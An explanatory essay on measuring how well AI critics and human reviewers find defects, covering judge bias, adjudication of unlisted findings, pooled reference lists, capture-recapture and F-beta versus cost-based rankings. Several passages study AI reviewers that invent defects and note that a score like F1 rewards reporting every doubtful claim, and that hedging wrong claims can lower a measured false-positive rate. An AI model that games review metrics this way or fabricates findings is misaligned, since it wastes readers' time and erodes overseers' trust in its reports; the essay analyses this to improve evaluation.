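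Three false matches are too few to give a precise value for e. The estimate is 3.2%, but the 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 9%. At the two ends of that interval, a critique with 30 findings would get false credit for about 18% or 94% of the defects it missed. The labelled pairs also came from comparisons involving AI reviews, so the study had to assume that GPT-5.4 makes errors at the same rates when it compares two human reviews. It calls this assumption plausible but untested. Comparing people with AI critics requires a similar assumption unless testers label pairs from both.

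### Judges from the critic's own family

An AI matcher might give more credit to a critic built on a model from the same company, perhaps because the writing is familiar. Zubeldia and colleagues tested for this with their panel of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They examined eight reviewing systems that each used models from only one of these companies. For each system, they compared the detection rate from the judge from the same company with the average rate from the other two judges on the same reviews.

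On average, same-family judges gave detection rates 1.4 percentage points lower than other judges did on astrophysics papers and 0.2 points lower on machine learning papers, where the difference could easily be chance. A judge that is lenient with every reviewer could look biased towards its own family, so the researchers also adjusted for each judge's overall leniency. For one GPT-5.5 reviewer on the astrophysics papers, this turned an apparent advantage of 1.4 points into a disadvantage of 1.0. The averages across all eight systems barely changed.

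This is reassuring for matching against a precise list of planted errors, where the judges agreed closely. If the entries were vaguer, judges would have to use more discretion, and self-preference might be easier to detect.

A panel of judges from several model families mainly protects against mistakes that only one judge makes. If three judges each wrongly accept 2% of unrelated pairs, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote wrongly accepts only about 0.12%. Across 30 findings, the chance of at least one false credit would drop from 45% to about 3.5%. If all three judges make the same mistakes, it stays at 45%.

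The human check on the astrophysics paper suggests that judges share some mistakes. The researcher decided that the reviews missed the planted error in 91 cases, and the panel gave credit in five of them (5.5%). With only one paper and one annotator, it is hard to know how typical this rate is, or whether the annotator was too strict.

The choice of judges can also affect the size of a lead. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical detected 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than GPT-5.5 did with the same long instructions. When the researchers removed the Google judge and treated ties between the other two as misses, the lead shrank to 2.6 points. Skepthical uses models from all three judges' companies, so no judge was independent of it.

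A panel also cannot reveal a preference that all its members share. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their test would not detect a shared liking for a certain style of review, though every reviewer in their study was an AI system, so such a preference might have affected them all similarly. It would matter more in a comparison between a person's terse notes and an AI critic's polished paragraphs, where every judge might give the AI the benefit of the doubt. Blind human labels from each protocol can expose this bias if the labellers aren't swayed by the same polish.

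## Judging findings that are not on the list

In the bicycle-hire example, 28 findings match nothing on the reference list: 21 from the AI critic, six from the person with the critic and one from the person alone. The original count treated all 28 as false positives, although some may be valid. Someone has to adjudicate them by checking each claim against the work itself.

### Why thorough overseers lose the most

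Suppose an overseer makes N findings, of which M match the list and V are valid extras. Then

measured precision = M / N

actual precision = (M + V) / N

V can't be negative, so the measured precision is a lower bound, but only if the matches are correct. If three of the critic's nine matches were false claims and none of its extras were valid, its actual precision would be 6/30, or 0.20, below the measured 0.30.

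Now suppose the testers judge all 28 extras. They find that nine of the critic's extras are valid. Four from the person working with the critic are also valid, and all four are among the critic's nine. The only extra from the person working alone is false.

| Protocol | Matched | Valid extras | False | Measured precision | Adjudicated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
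| AI critic alone | 9 | 9 | 12 | 9/30 = 0.30 | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| Person with critic | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

Adjudication doubles the critic's precision and moves the person with the critic from second place to first.

The size of the correction depends on the share of an overseer's valid findings that are on the list, which is all of them for the person alone and half for the critic. This share tends to fall as overseers find more, because a list of ten defects can match at most ten of their findings. An ideal overseer who reported all 19 known defects and nothing else would have a measured precision of 10/19, or 0.53, well below the 0.80 of the person alone, who missed 15 of the 19. Careful list-making reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and even the experts' list in CODEREVIEWBENCH has gaps.

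Testers have several remedies, which they can combine:

| Remedy | Work required | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicate every extra | One check per extra finding | Adjudicators may accept persuasive but wrong claims |
| Adjudicate a random sample | Fewer checks | Adds random error and leaves most valid extras unidentified |
| Report three classes | A label for every finding | The middle class may contain harmless remarks |
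| Use clean copies | More reviews, plus adjudication | Clean copies still have natural defects |
| Pool valid extras into a larger list | A check of every extra, plus merging of duplicates | Favours the overseers who contributed to the pool |

### Checking every extra or only a sample

To judge a finding that is not on the list, an adjudicator needs the critiqued work more than the list. If the critic claims that the bicycle program drops trips from stations that later closed, the adjudicator can look up such a trip and check whether the totals include it. A complaint that the report should have allowed for the weather is harder to settle, because competent analysts could disagree about it. Forcing a yes or no would hide that disagreement, so adjudicators should be able to answer "can't tell".

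Judges should also apply the standard of seriousness that the testers used for the reference list. Otherwise an overseer could raise its precision by adding true but trivial remarks about spelling and variable names.

Checking every extra is easy with 28 findings but not with several thousand, where the obvious way to save work is to check a random sample. Suppose the testers check seven of the critic's 21 extras and find three valid. Scaling up gives 3/7 × 21 = 9 valid extras and a precision of 0.60, which happens to be exactly right. But with such a small sample, the estimate could easily have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. Sampling works much better on a large study. If a protocol has 2,000 extras and half are valid, checking 200 of them gives the valid share to within about 7 percentage points.

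Each protocol needs its own sample. Across all three bicycle protocols, 13 of the 28 extras are valid, or 46%. If the testers applied that rate to every protocol, the estimated precision would be 0.89 for the person alone and 0.73 for the person with the critic, which reverses their true order.

The sample also has to represent the findings that the testers want to draw conclusions about. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. To estimate its precision, they sampled 60 papers, examined all 316 of its flags in them by hand, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Sampling whole papers is sensible because most of the effort goes into understanding the paper. But they drew the 60 only from papers with at least one flag that the checker considered potentially substantive, which made up between 24%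 and 36% of papers, depending on the venue. The checker's precision on the rest could be different.

Sampling the findings that are not on the list gives an estimate of how many are valid, but doesn't show which ones. The estimate can therefore be used to correct precision, but not to add the missing entries to the reference list.

### Confirmed, plausible and fabricated

Another option is to stop forcing extras into the same category as errors. *SWE-PRBench* takes its reference list from comments that engineers wrote while reviewing real code changes. GPT-5.2 then puts each comment from an AI reviewer into one of three classes:

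- **Confirmed:** it raises the same underlying issue as an engineer's comment, in the same area of the code, and calls for the same type of change.
- **Plausible:** it makes a factually correct observation about the visible code, but no engineer raised it.
- **Fabricated:** it refers to code that the reviewer was not shown, or makes a factually incorrect claim.

Separating the last two classes shows differences between models that recall does not measure. On a sample of 100 code changes, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 30.6% of the engineers' issues and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 29.7% when they saw only the change itself. Averaged over three amounts of surrounding context, however, 34.6% of Haiku's comments were fabricated, compared with 22.7% of Sonnet's. Two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, found 22.0% and 22.3% of the issues, but 19.3% and 41.7% of their comments were fabricated.

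The benchmark's overall score subtracts points for fabricated comments but not for plausible ones, unless more than 70% of a reviewer's comments are plausible. That small penalty seems reasonable for taking up the reader's time, but it would be unfair as a penalty for inaccuracy, because a reviewer could exceed 70% by finding real problems that busy engineers had not mentioned.

"Plausible" is a weaker label than "valid". A comment that a function is 40 lines long would count as plausible because it is true, even if nothing needs correcting. In a comparison of protocols, the middle class should require an actual defect, and true remarks that don't identify a defect should have a separate class.

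The labels are also uncertain. In a blind check of 30 comments, ten from each class, independent labels matched GPT-5.2's on 25. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 127 comments from GPT-4o-mini, its labels matched GPT-5.2's on 78.7% of them (kappa 0.616). Disagreement on this scale could account for a difference of a few percentage points between two protocols.

### Why a clean copy still has defects

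A clean copy has no planted defects, but it may still have defects that were in the original, so a review's findings on it can't all be assumed false.

Published papers often contain several mistakes, even after peer review. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers (99.2%), and an average of 4.66 per paper. If 83.2% of all its flags were right, the papers contained an average of nearly four real mistakes each. The checker probably missed others too. When the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, it found 60% of them, not counting any mistakes that were already there. If it also finds 60% of natural mistakes, the average would be about 6.5 per paper. This is a rough guess, since planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Most of the confirmed mistakes were fairly minor.

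The findings on a clean copy therefore need to be judged as well. A clean copy is useful because it shows how an overseer behaves when nobody has added defects.

### Twelve reviewers on clean and altered papers

Zubeldia and colleagues used clean copies, planted errors and adjudication together. They used 15 machine learning papers in addition to the 15 astrophysics papers. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies, and each altered copy contained one citation, one numerical, one mathematical and one general error. The exception was one astrophysics paper, which had too few equations for mathematical errors. This left 357 errors in total, 177 in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning.

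They tested twelve reviewers. Six were combinations of a model (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) and a prompt (a one-sentence request for a referee report or a 978-line set of instructions). Two more used Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, with the same two prompts. The other four were the researchers' own system, Skepthical, and three publicly available reviewers, one of which they ran only on astrophysics.

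For the clean copies, GPT-4.1 first extracted the flags that clearly asserted an error and sorted them into the four kinds. The next step depended on the kind:

- **Citations:** two AI judges read the cited papers, and a third broke ties.
- **Numbers:** GPT-4.1 turned the flag into a calculation, a second call confirmed that the numbers appeared in the paper, and a program ran the calculation.
- **Mathematics:** Skepthical's mathematics module checked the flag with computer algebra and dimensional analysis.
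- **General issues:** three AI judges read the paper.

Each flag was then classified as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. The false-positive rate is the number of clearly false flags divided by the total number of flags on the clean copies, so ambiguous flags count only in the denominator.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics: errors found | Astrophysics: false-positive rate | Machine learning: errors found | Machine learning: false-positive rate |
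|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 5.6% | 51.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
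| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 7.4% | 34.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 3.5% |

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the three public reviewers, found 40.7% of the astrophysics errors, with a false-positive rate below 9%. The other two, small open models trained to review papers, found less than 3% of the errors in either field and had the highest false-positive rates.

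With the same model and tools, Claude Code found more than twice the share of errors in both astrophysics and machine learning when it was given the long prompt instead of the one-sentence request. It also wrote and ran scripts to check calculations, which it never did with the shorter request. Skepthical did significantly better than GPT-5.5 with the long prompt in astrophysics. It did worse in machine learning, but that difference was not significant. Its advantage in astrophysics came largely from reading the cited papers. It found 46.7% of the citation errors there, and no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already, Claude Code found 60.0% of the citation errors and Skepthical found 53.3%.

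Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three were judged clearly false on adjudication. Treating every flag outside the planted list as false would have made a fairly careful reviewer appear to invent about seven problems per paper.

They also separate reviewers with similar recall. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with a 471-word prompt found nearly as many errors as Skepthical, but 17.1% of its flags on clean copies were false, compared with 2.8% of Skepthical's.

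The false-positive rate can be misleading, though, because it depends on how many correct or ambiguous flags a reviewer raises. On the machine learning papers, the long prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false positives from 12 to 9, but it reduced total flags proportionally more, from 131 to 69, so the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 13.0%. Someone who has to investigate the flags might still prefer the second set, which has 0.6 false positives per paper instead of 0.8. Testers should report the number of false positives per clean copy as well as the rate.

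These rates are only as reliable as the adjudication. On the machine learning papers, the adjudication rejected 67% of the mathematics flags from the stronger systems, and in both fields mathematics accounted for half of all false positives. Skepthical's own module decided these cases, so a systematic error in that module could both produce a false flag and confirm it. GPT-4.1 also left out tentative points, so a reviewer could lower its false-positive rate by hedging its wrong claims.

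The judges of general issues often disagreed with one another as well. The correlations between their verdicts ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 when judges only had to match reviews against the planted list. The human check covered only the matching decisions, not the false-positive verdicts. Judging unlisted findings is harder than matching because there is no written answer to compare them with, so it needs more human checking.

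Adjudication is fairly cheap when AI models do it. Adjudicating the flags on clean copies cost about $43 for astrophysics and $23 for machine learning, compared with $352 and $272 for running the reviewers. Human adjudication would be far more expensive, which is a reason to reserve it for a sample from each protocol.

### Pooling the valid findings

Adjudicated extras can also extend the reference list. In the bicycle example, the nine valid extras are nine different defects, so the list grows from ten to 19. Every protocol's recall then changes:

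| Protocol | Recall on the original list | Recall on the pooled list |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/19 = 0.21 |
| AI critic alone | 9/10 = 0.90 | 18/19 = 0.95 |
| Person with critic | 6/10 = 0.60 | 10/19 = 0.53 |

On the longer list, the critic's recall rises and everyone else's falls. The longer list is more complete, but the comparison is partly circular because the critic found all nine of the added defects, so its recall on them is 100% by construction. The change could only lower the recall of the person working alone, since any defect that both the person and the critic missed is still absent from the list.

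Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use pooling because they think the true number of flaws in a paper cannot be observed. They compared human reviews of 600 machine learning papers with reviews from five AI systems. An AI model extracts every criticism from the reviews of a paper and groups those that describe the same problem. The model then rereads the paper and discards criticisms it considers invalid. The rest form the reference list, and the model labels each one critical or minor. A flaw is critical if fixing it requires new experiments, a revised proof or a change to a central claim, and minor if an editorial change is enough.

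| Reviewer | Recall, critical flaws | Recall, minor flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer2 | 0.644 | 0.470 |
| DeepReview | 0.349 | 0.231 |
| Human | 0.311 | 0.253 |
| TreeReview | 0.245 | 0.316 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.223 | 0.179 |
| SEA | 0.197 | 0.208 |

Reviewer2 finds about twice as many of the known critical flaws as the human reviewers. It also reports unusually many valid flaws, so it must have supplied much of the list. Without it, the list would be shorter and the other reviewers would have higher recall. Reviewer2 may well be the most thorough of the six, but the size of its lead partly depends on which other reviewers were in the study.

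The pool is also only as good as the verification. Phan and colleagues asked 15 senior researchers to check a subset of 25 papers. They agreed with the AI model on whether a flaw was valid 78.2% of the time, and the F1 score for the "valid" label was 0.880. Together, these figures imply that almost all the agreement was on flaws that both the researchers and the model judged valid. A model that accepted every criticism could have done about as well, so the check is weak evidence of whether this one can recognise an invalid criticism.

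Their finding that no reviewer, human or AI, invented a critical flaw may also be a product of the procedure. They report that 3.6% of Reviewer2's flaws and 16.2% of CycleReviewer's were invalid. But the instructions ask the model to assign a severity only if the flaw is valid, so few invalid flaws were likely to be labeled "critical".

Researchers in information retrieval have dealt with the same circularity for decades. They cannot read every document in a large collection to decide which are relevant to a query, so they pool the top results from many search systems, have people judge those, and assume everything else is irrelevant. Systems that contributed to the pool have had their top results judged, but a later system may find relevant documents that nobody has judged, and these count against it.

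Justin Zobel examined this problem in 1998 using TREC, a series of retrieval experiments. He tested for bias by removing the relevant documents that only one system had found and scoring that system again. The systems' relative performance appeared reliable, but their measured recall was too high because the pools had missed many relevant documents.

The same test is easy to run on the bicycle protocols. The critic was the only protocol to find five of the nine additions. Without those five, the list has 14 defects, and the critic's precision against it is 13/30, or 0.43, instead of 0.60. The critic would also have scored 0.43 if it had been run after the testers finished the pool and nobody had adjudicated its new findings. The score for the person with the critic does not change in this test, because that protocol contributed no defect that the critic had not also found. A comparison of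 three protocols can depend heavily on one of them, whereas TREC could draw on dozens of systems.

Whenever testers add a protocol, they should therefore judge whether its unlisted findings are real defects, add those that are to the list, and recalculate recall for all the other protocols. They should also keep reporting recall on the original list, which misses more defects but was compiled without using the protocols' findings.

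### Estimating the defects that nobody found

Even a pooled list contains only defects that somebody found. Capture-recapture estimates how many defects remain unfound. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many of a second catch carry the mark. Software engineers have used the same idea to decide whether a program needs another inspection.

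Suppose two reviewers inspect a program separately. The first finds 12 defects and the second finds 10, with six in common. The first reviewer has found six of the second's ten, or 60%. If those ten are typical of all the defects, the first reviewer's 12 should also be about 60% of the total:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Between them they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about four remain.

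One wrong match makes a large difference to the estimate, which would be 24 with five shared defects and about 17 with seven. Testers also have to remove false findings before they apply the formula. If each reviewer had made three false claims that the other had not, and nobody had checked them, the formula would give 15 × 13 / 6, or about 33.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes the reviewers' successes are independent. Suppose the program has 30 defects, and neither reviewer can notice ten of them. Those ten might be omissions, like the seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's benchmark. If the reviewers find 12 and 10 of the other 20, with six in common, the formula still gives 20, because the defects neither can notice don't affect any number in it.

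Differences in difficulty cause a milder form of the same error. Suppose ten of the 30 defects are obvious and 20 are obscure, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each obvious one and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each finds 11 defects, and about 8.3 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 15. Together they have found about 14, so the estimated number remaining is about one, but the actual number is about 16. The estimate is too low because the reviewers overlap mostly on defects that are easy for both, and the formula treats this overlap as evidence that they were thorough.

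Planted errors allow a test of the formula because their true total is known. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 125 of the 177 errors and Claude Code with the long prompt found 108. Zubeldia and colleagues report a correlation of 0.27 between the two sets of detections, which implies that both systems found the same 87 errors. The formula then gives a total of about 155. Together the systems found 146 errors, so the formula implies that about nine remain, but the actual number is 31.

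The estimate is much more accurate within a single kind of error. For citations, the systems found 21 and 12 errors with six in common, which gives an estimate of 42 when the true number is 45. For numerical errors, the estimate is 45, which is correct. Both systems caught a much smaller share of the citation errors than of the numerical ones, so mixing the two kinds creates overlap unrelated to how thorough the systems are. Estimating each kind separately and adding the results should usually be more accurate, if there are enough defects of each kind.

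This method works poorly on the bicycle protocols. The person who used the critic had read its output, so that person's findings are not independent of the critic's. If all ten of that person's valid findings are among the critic's 18, the formula gives a total of 18, fewer than the 19 defects already known. The person who worked alone was independent of the critic but found only four defects. If the critic found all four, the estimate is again 18, and if it missed one, the estimate is 24.

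## How the balance of precision and recall changes the ranking

Ranking the three bicycle protocols requires one more decision: how much a found defect is worth compared with a false finding. F-beta expresses this through b. The formula is quicker to use in a slightly different form. True and false positives add up to the number of findings, N, and true positives and missed defects add up to the length of the list, L, so

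F-beta = (1 + b²)TP / (N + b²L)

The table applies this to the original list of ten defects and to the enlarged list of 19, which includes the nine valid extras.

| List | Protocol | TP | N | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Person alone | 4 | 5 | 5/7.5 = 0.67 | 8/15 = 0.53 | 20/45 = 0.44 |
| Original | AI critic alone | 9 | 30 | 11.25/32.5 = 0.35 | 18/40 = 0.45 | 45/70 = 0.64 |
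| Original | Person with critic | 6 | 12 | 7.5/14.5 = 0.52 | 12/22 = 0.55 | 30/52 = 0.58 |
| Enlarged | Person alone | 4 | 5 | 5/9.75 = 0.51 | 8/24 = 0.33 | 20/81 = 0.25 |
| Enlarged | AI critic alone | 18 | 30 | 22.5/34.75 = 0.65 | 36/49 = 0.73 | 90/106 = 0.85 |
| Enlarged | Person with critic | 10 | 12 | 12.5/16.75 = 0.75 | 20/31 = 0.65 | 50/88 = 0.57 |

On the original list, the person alone ranks first on F0.5, the person with the critic on F1, and the critic on F2. On the enlarged list, the person with the critic ranks first on F0.5, and the critic ranks first on F1 and F2.

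The F1 result on the original list is very close. One more false finding would cut the score of the person with the critic to 12/23, or 0.52, and put the person alone in front. Lowering b from 1 to 0.9 would do the same, because the two tie at b = 0.95, and any reason for choosing 1 would probably support 0.9 equally well. The person with the critic leads from b = 0.95 to b = 1.55, where the critic alone overtakes.

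### Replacing b with costs

It is also hard to say what a b of 1 or 2 means to somebody who has to use the review. A more direct approach is to give each defect found a value v and each false finding a cost c:

net value = v × TP − c × FP

The table uses the original list and measures value in units of c.

| Protocol | Net value | v/c = 2 | v/c = 4 | v/c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 4v − c | 7 | 15 | 23 |
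| Person with critic | 6v − 6c | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| AI critic alone | 9v − 21c | −3 | 15 | 33 |

The person with the critic finds two more defects than the person alone but makes five more false findings, so the pair ranks higher when v/c is above 2.5. The critic alone finds three more defects than the pair but makes 15 more false findings, so it ranks first when v/c is above 5. On the enlarged list, the critic alone finds eight more defects than the pair and makes ten more false findings, so it ranks above the pair when v/c is above 1.25.

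F-beta is never negative, so it can't show that a review is worse than no review. When v/c is 2, for example, the critic's review has a negative net value for the reader.

The other is less obvious. The count formula makes b² look like a fixed exchange rate between missed defects and false positives. But finding a defect also raises the numerator, and the effect of that depends on the score so far. Suppose an overseer is considering one more finding, which has probability p of matching a defect that they haven't yet reported. The finding adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, (1 + b²)p to the numerator, so it raises the score when

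p > F / (1 + b²)

where F is the current score. For F1, the threshold is half the current score. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the corresponding result for programs that sort items into two classes: the best threshold is half the highest F1 that the program can achieve.

Under the cost model, the finding is worth reporting when p > c/(v + c), whatever else is in the review. Setting the two thresholds equal gives the cost ratio that F-beta implies:

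implied v/c = (1 + b² − F) / F

| Current score | F1: lowest p worth reporting | F1: implied v/c | F2: lowest p worth reporting | F2: implied v/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.02 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 4.6 |

Under F1, an overseer who is doing badly gains by reporting any claim with more than a 5% chance of being right, while an excellent one should withhold a claim with a 40% chance. A claim takes the same time to check in both cases. Lipton and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a classifier with no information gets its highest expected F1 by labelling every item positive. By the same logic, a reviewer who can't tell a good equation from a bad one should report all of them.

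In *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015) prove that maximising F-beta is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of misses and false positives. Nobody knows the right weights in advance, so they train several classifiers with different weights and keep the one with the best F-beta. Testers who can estimate v/c for their own setting don't need to search for the weights this way.

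### Why OpenAI's code reviewer favours precision

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, used a cost model of this kind to explain a product decision. OpenAI trained a version of its coding agent, Codex, to review code changes, and deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. Their argument is that programmers will bypass a reviewer that wastes their time, and a reviewer that everyone ignores catches nothing. They want each finding to have a high value of

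P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The simpler model omits the reader's effort of checking every finding, including the correct ones. If checking each of the N findings takes effort k, the net value of a review becomes v × TP − k × N − c × FP.

Checking time matters most for the critic, which makes 30 findings. Suppose finding a defect saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a finding takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. On the original list, the person alone saves a net 185 minutes, the person with the critic 210, and the critic alone 135. If checking took no time, the critic alone would come first, saving 435 minutes.

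Ten minutes may be optimistic. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalls several comments that looked wrong at first but turned out to be right after an hour of investigation.

Using a single v for all defects is also a simplification. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a correct comment can have negative value, for example if it reports a typo in a private research notebook. They let users change the balance by giving the reviewer written instructions for a particular task or codebase.

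For automated checks during training, they recommend the opposite balance. A check that helps train a code-writing model should catch as many mistakes as possible, and they accept that it may be over-sensitive. No programmer has to read the false alarms, so k is close to zero. Two teams at the same company could therefore reasonably choose different reviewers from the same counts.

OpenAI reports that programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. This figure only approximates precision, because a programmer can ignore a valid comment or act on a trivial one, and OpenAI is reporting on its own product. It doesn't measure recall, since programmers can't respond to comments the reviewer never made.

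### Protocols that win at every balance

The balance doesn't matter when one protocol has both higher precision and higher recall than another. The better protocol's F-beta is then higher for every b. Its net value is also higher at every v/c where the weaker review is worth reading, because it finds more defects, with fewer false findings per defect found. On the enlarged bicycle list, the person with the critic has higher precision than the person alone (0.83 to 0.80) and higher recall (0.53 to 0.21).

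Systems beat a baseline on both precision and recall less often than published tables suggest. Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues (2014) examined four papers from a 2009 language-processing conference in *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio*. In each paper, the system with the best F1 beat the baseline on one of the two measures and lost to it on the other. They also re-ranked the entries in a contest to sort web pages about people who share a name. A trivial method that put every page in its own group beat many of the submitted systems when precision and recall had equal weight, but came last when recall had more weight.

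Their remedy is to count the individual test items on which one system beats the other on both precision and recall. The more of these items there are, the less the overall result depends on the weights. In their experiments, a lead supported by many such items was also more likely to reappear on a different set of test items. Testers can do the same with any set of reviewed documents, since it requires only each document's precision and recall.

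A recent comparison of code reviewers shows how far a choice of b can move a system. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, tested their own review agent against the review functions of Claude Code and Codex, using several AI models. The test set had 200 code changes with 1,505 comments that experts had verified, and an AI judge decided the matches. They published the counts for all twelve configurations, so it is possible to calculate any F-beta from them:

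| Tool | Model | Comments | Matched | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 889 | 301 | 0.297 | 0.251 | 0.218 |
| OpenCodeReview | Qwen3.7-Max | 1,096 | 276 | 0.234 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
| OpenCodeReview | GPT-5.5 | 728 | 234 | 0.265 | 0.210 | 0.173 |
| OpenCodeReview | GLM-5.1 | 820 | 237 | 0.248 | 0.204 | 0.173 |
| OpenCodeReview | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 624 | 191 | 0.239 | 0.179 | 0.144 |
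| OpenCodeReview | Claude Opus 4.8 | 465 | 176 | 0.262 | 0.179 | 0.136 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,200 | 191 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.7-Max | 4,260 | 351 | 0.095 | 0.122 | 0.171 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 3,742 | 313 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.160 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5,980 | 435 | 0.086 | 0.116 | 0.181 |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2,945 | 243 | 0.091 | 0.109 | 0.136 |
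| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 266 | 74 | 0.144 | 0.084 | 0.059 |

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 ranks last on F0.5, tenth on F1 and third on F2. OpenCodeReview with the same model ranks first on all three scores, and it beats seven of the other eleven configurations on both precision and recall.

On each of the five models that both tools used, however, OpenCodeReview has higher precision and Claude Code has higher recall. Claude Code ranks higher only at an extreme balance, when a found defect is worth more than 37 to 48 false findings, depending on the model. With Opus 4.6, the tools tie at a v/c of 37, which corresponds to a b of only 2.65. Reading b², which is about 7, as the exchange rate would therefore understate it by a factor of about five.

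This analysis treats unmatched comments as false. If half of the unmatched comments from both tools were valid and described different defects, the tie with Opus 4.6 would come at a v/c of about 1 instead of 37. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a useful comment outside the list counts as an error, but they argue that the experts' verification makes this less likely. Checking a sample of unmatched comments from each tool would show roughly how many are valid. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which publishes OpenCodeReview, and several helped create the test set.

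### Curves and fixed budgets

A protocol's precision and recall apply to only one setting. The bicycle critic wrote 30 findings, but with other instructions it might have written 12. Trębacz calls the number of issues to report the most basic "knob" on an AI reviewer. GPT-5 has high recall and low precision when told to list everything, and the reverse when told to report only serious bugs. OpenAI's earlier research critic, CriticGPT, also had an adjustable trade-off between precision and recall.

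Testers can see the whole trade-off if the overseer ranks its findings by confidence. They calculate precision and recall for the first finding, then for the first two, and so on, and plot the results as a curve. Two critics with identical totals can have very different curves. Suppose one critic ranks its 30 findings well and another puts them in random order. On the original bicycle list, the numbers of matches could be:

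| Findings kept | Critic with a good ranking | Critic with a random ranking (average) | Person who wrote that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 (alone) |
| 12 | 7 | 3.6 | 6 (with critic) |
| 30 | 9 | 9 | – |

If the critic ranks its findings well, its first 12 have a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.70, both higher than for the person with the critic. If the order is random, the first 12 are much worse than the person's findings. The original table doesn't show which case holds, so the critic may score lower there only because it reports too many findings.

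Precision-recall curves often cross, and reducing each curve to a single number then brings back the problem of how to balance precision and recall. Amigó and colleagues discuss two common summaries. The point where precision equals recall gives the two rates equal importance, while the area under the curve gives equal importance to performance at low and high recall. In both cases, different weights could reverse the order of two systems.

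It is often better to compare recall within a limit that matters to the reader. If reading time is limited, testers can fix the number of findings, as Xi and colleagues do with their top-k scores. If the reader will tolerate only so many false alarms, testers can fix the number of false findings per item. With a limit of six false findings, the well-ranked critic finds at least seven bicycle defects, because only five of its first 12 findings are false, while the person with the critic finds six. A limit on false findings requires adjudication, because otherwise valid findings that are missing from the list will count towards it.

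Both methods are harder to apply to human reviewers. If a person writes five findings, the curve ends at the fifth, and extending it would be guesswork. Testers can ask people to rank their findings and list doubtful ones separately. These requests might change how people review, so everyone in the study should get the same instructions.

### Averaging over several pieces of work

Most studies use more than one piece of work, and the way they combine the items can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the testers add a one-page memo with a single defect. The person with the critic reports that defect and nothing else, while the critic reports it along with four false findings. Together with the enlarged bicycle list, this gives:

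| F1 calculation | Person with critic | AI critic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle analysis only | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Memo only | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Mean of the two F1 scores | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| F1 of the mean precision and mean recall | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| F1 of the pooled counts | 22/33 = 0.67 | 38/55 = 0.69 |

The person with the critic leads on both averages, but the critic alone leads when the testers pool the counts. With pooling, the much longer bicycle analysis decides the result, whereas with averaging, four false findings on a one-page memo greatly lower the critic's score. Pooling seems right for estimating how many defects a protocol would catch across a large body of work. Averaging makes more sense if each document goes to a different reader.

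The choice also affects the reviews if developers train a critic to maximise the score. Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier with fixed predicted probabilities can assign very different labels depending on which kind of averaged F1 it is set to maximise.

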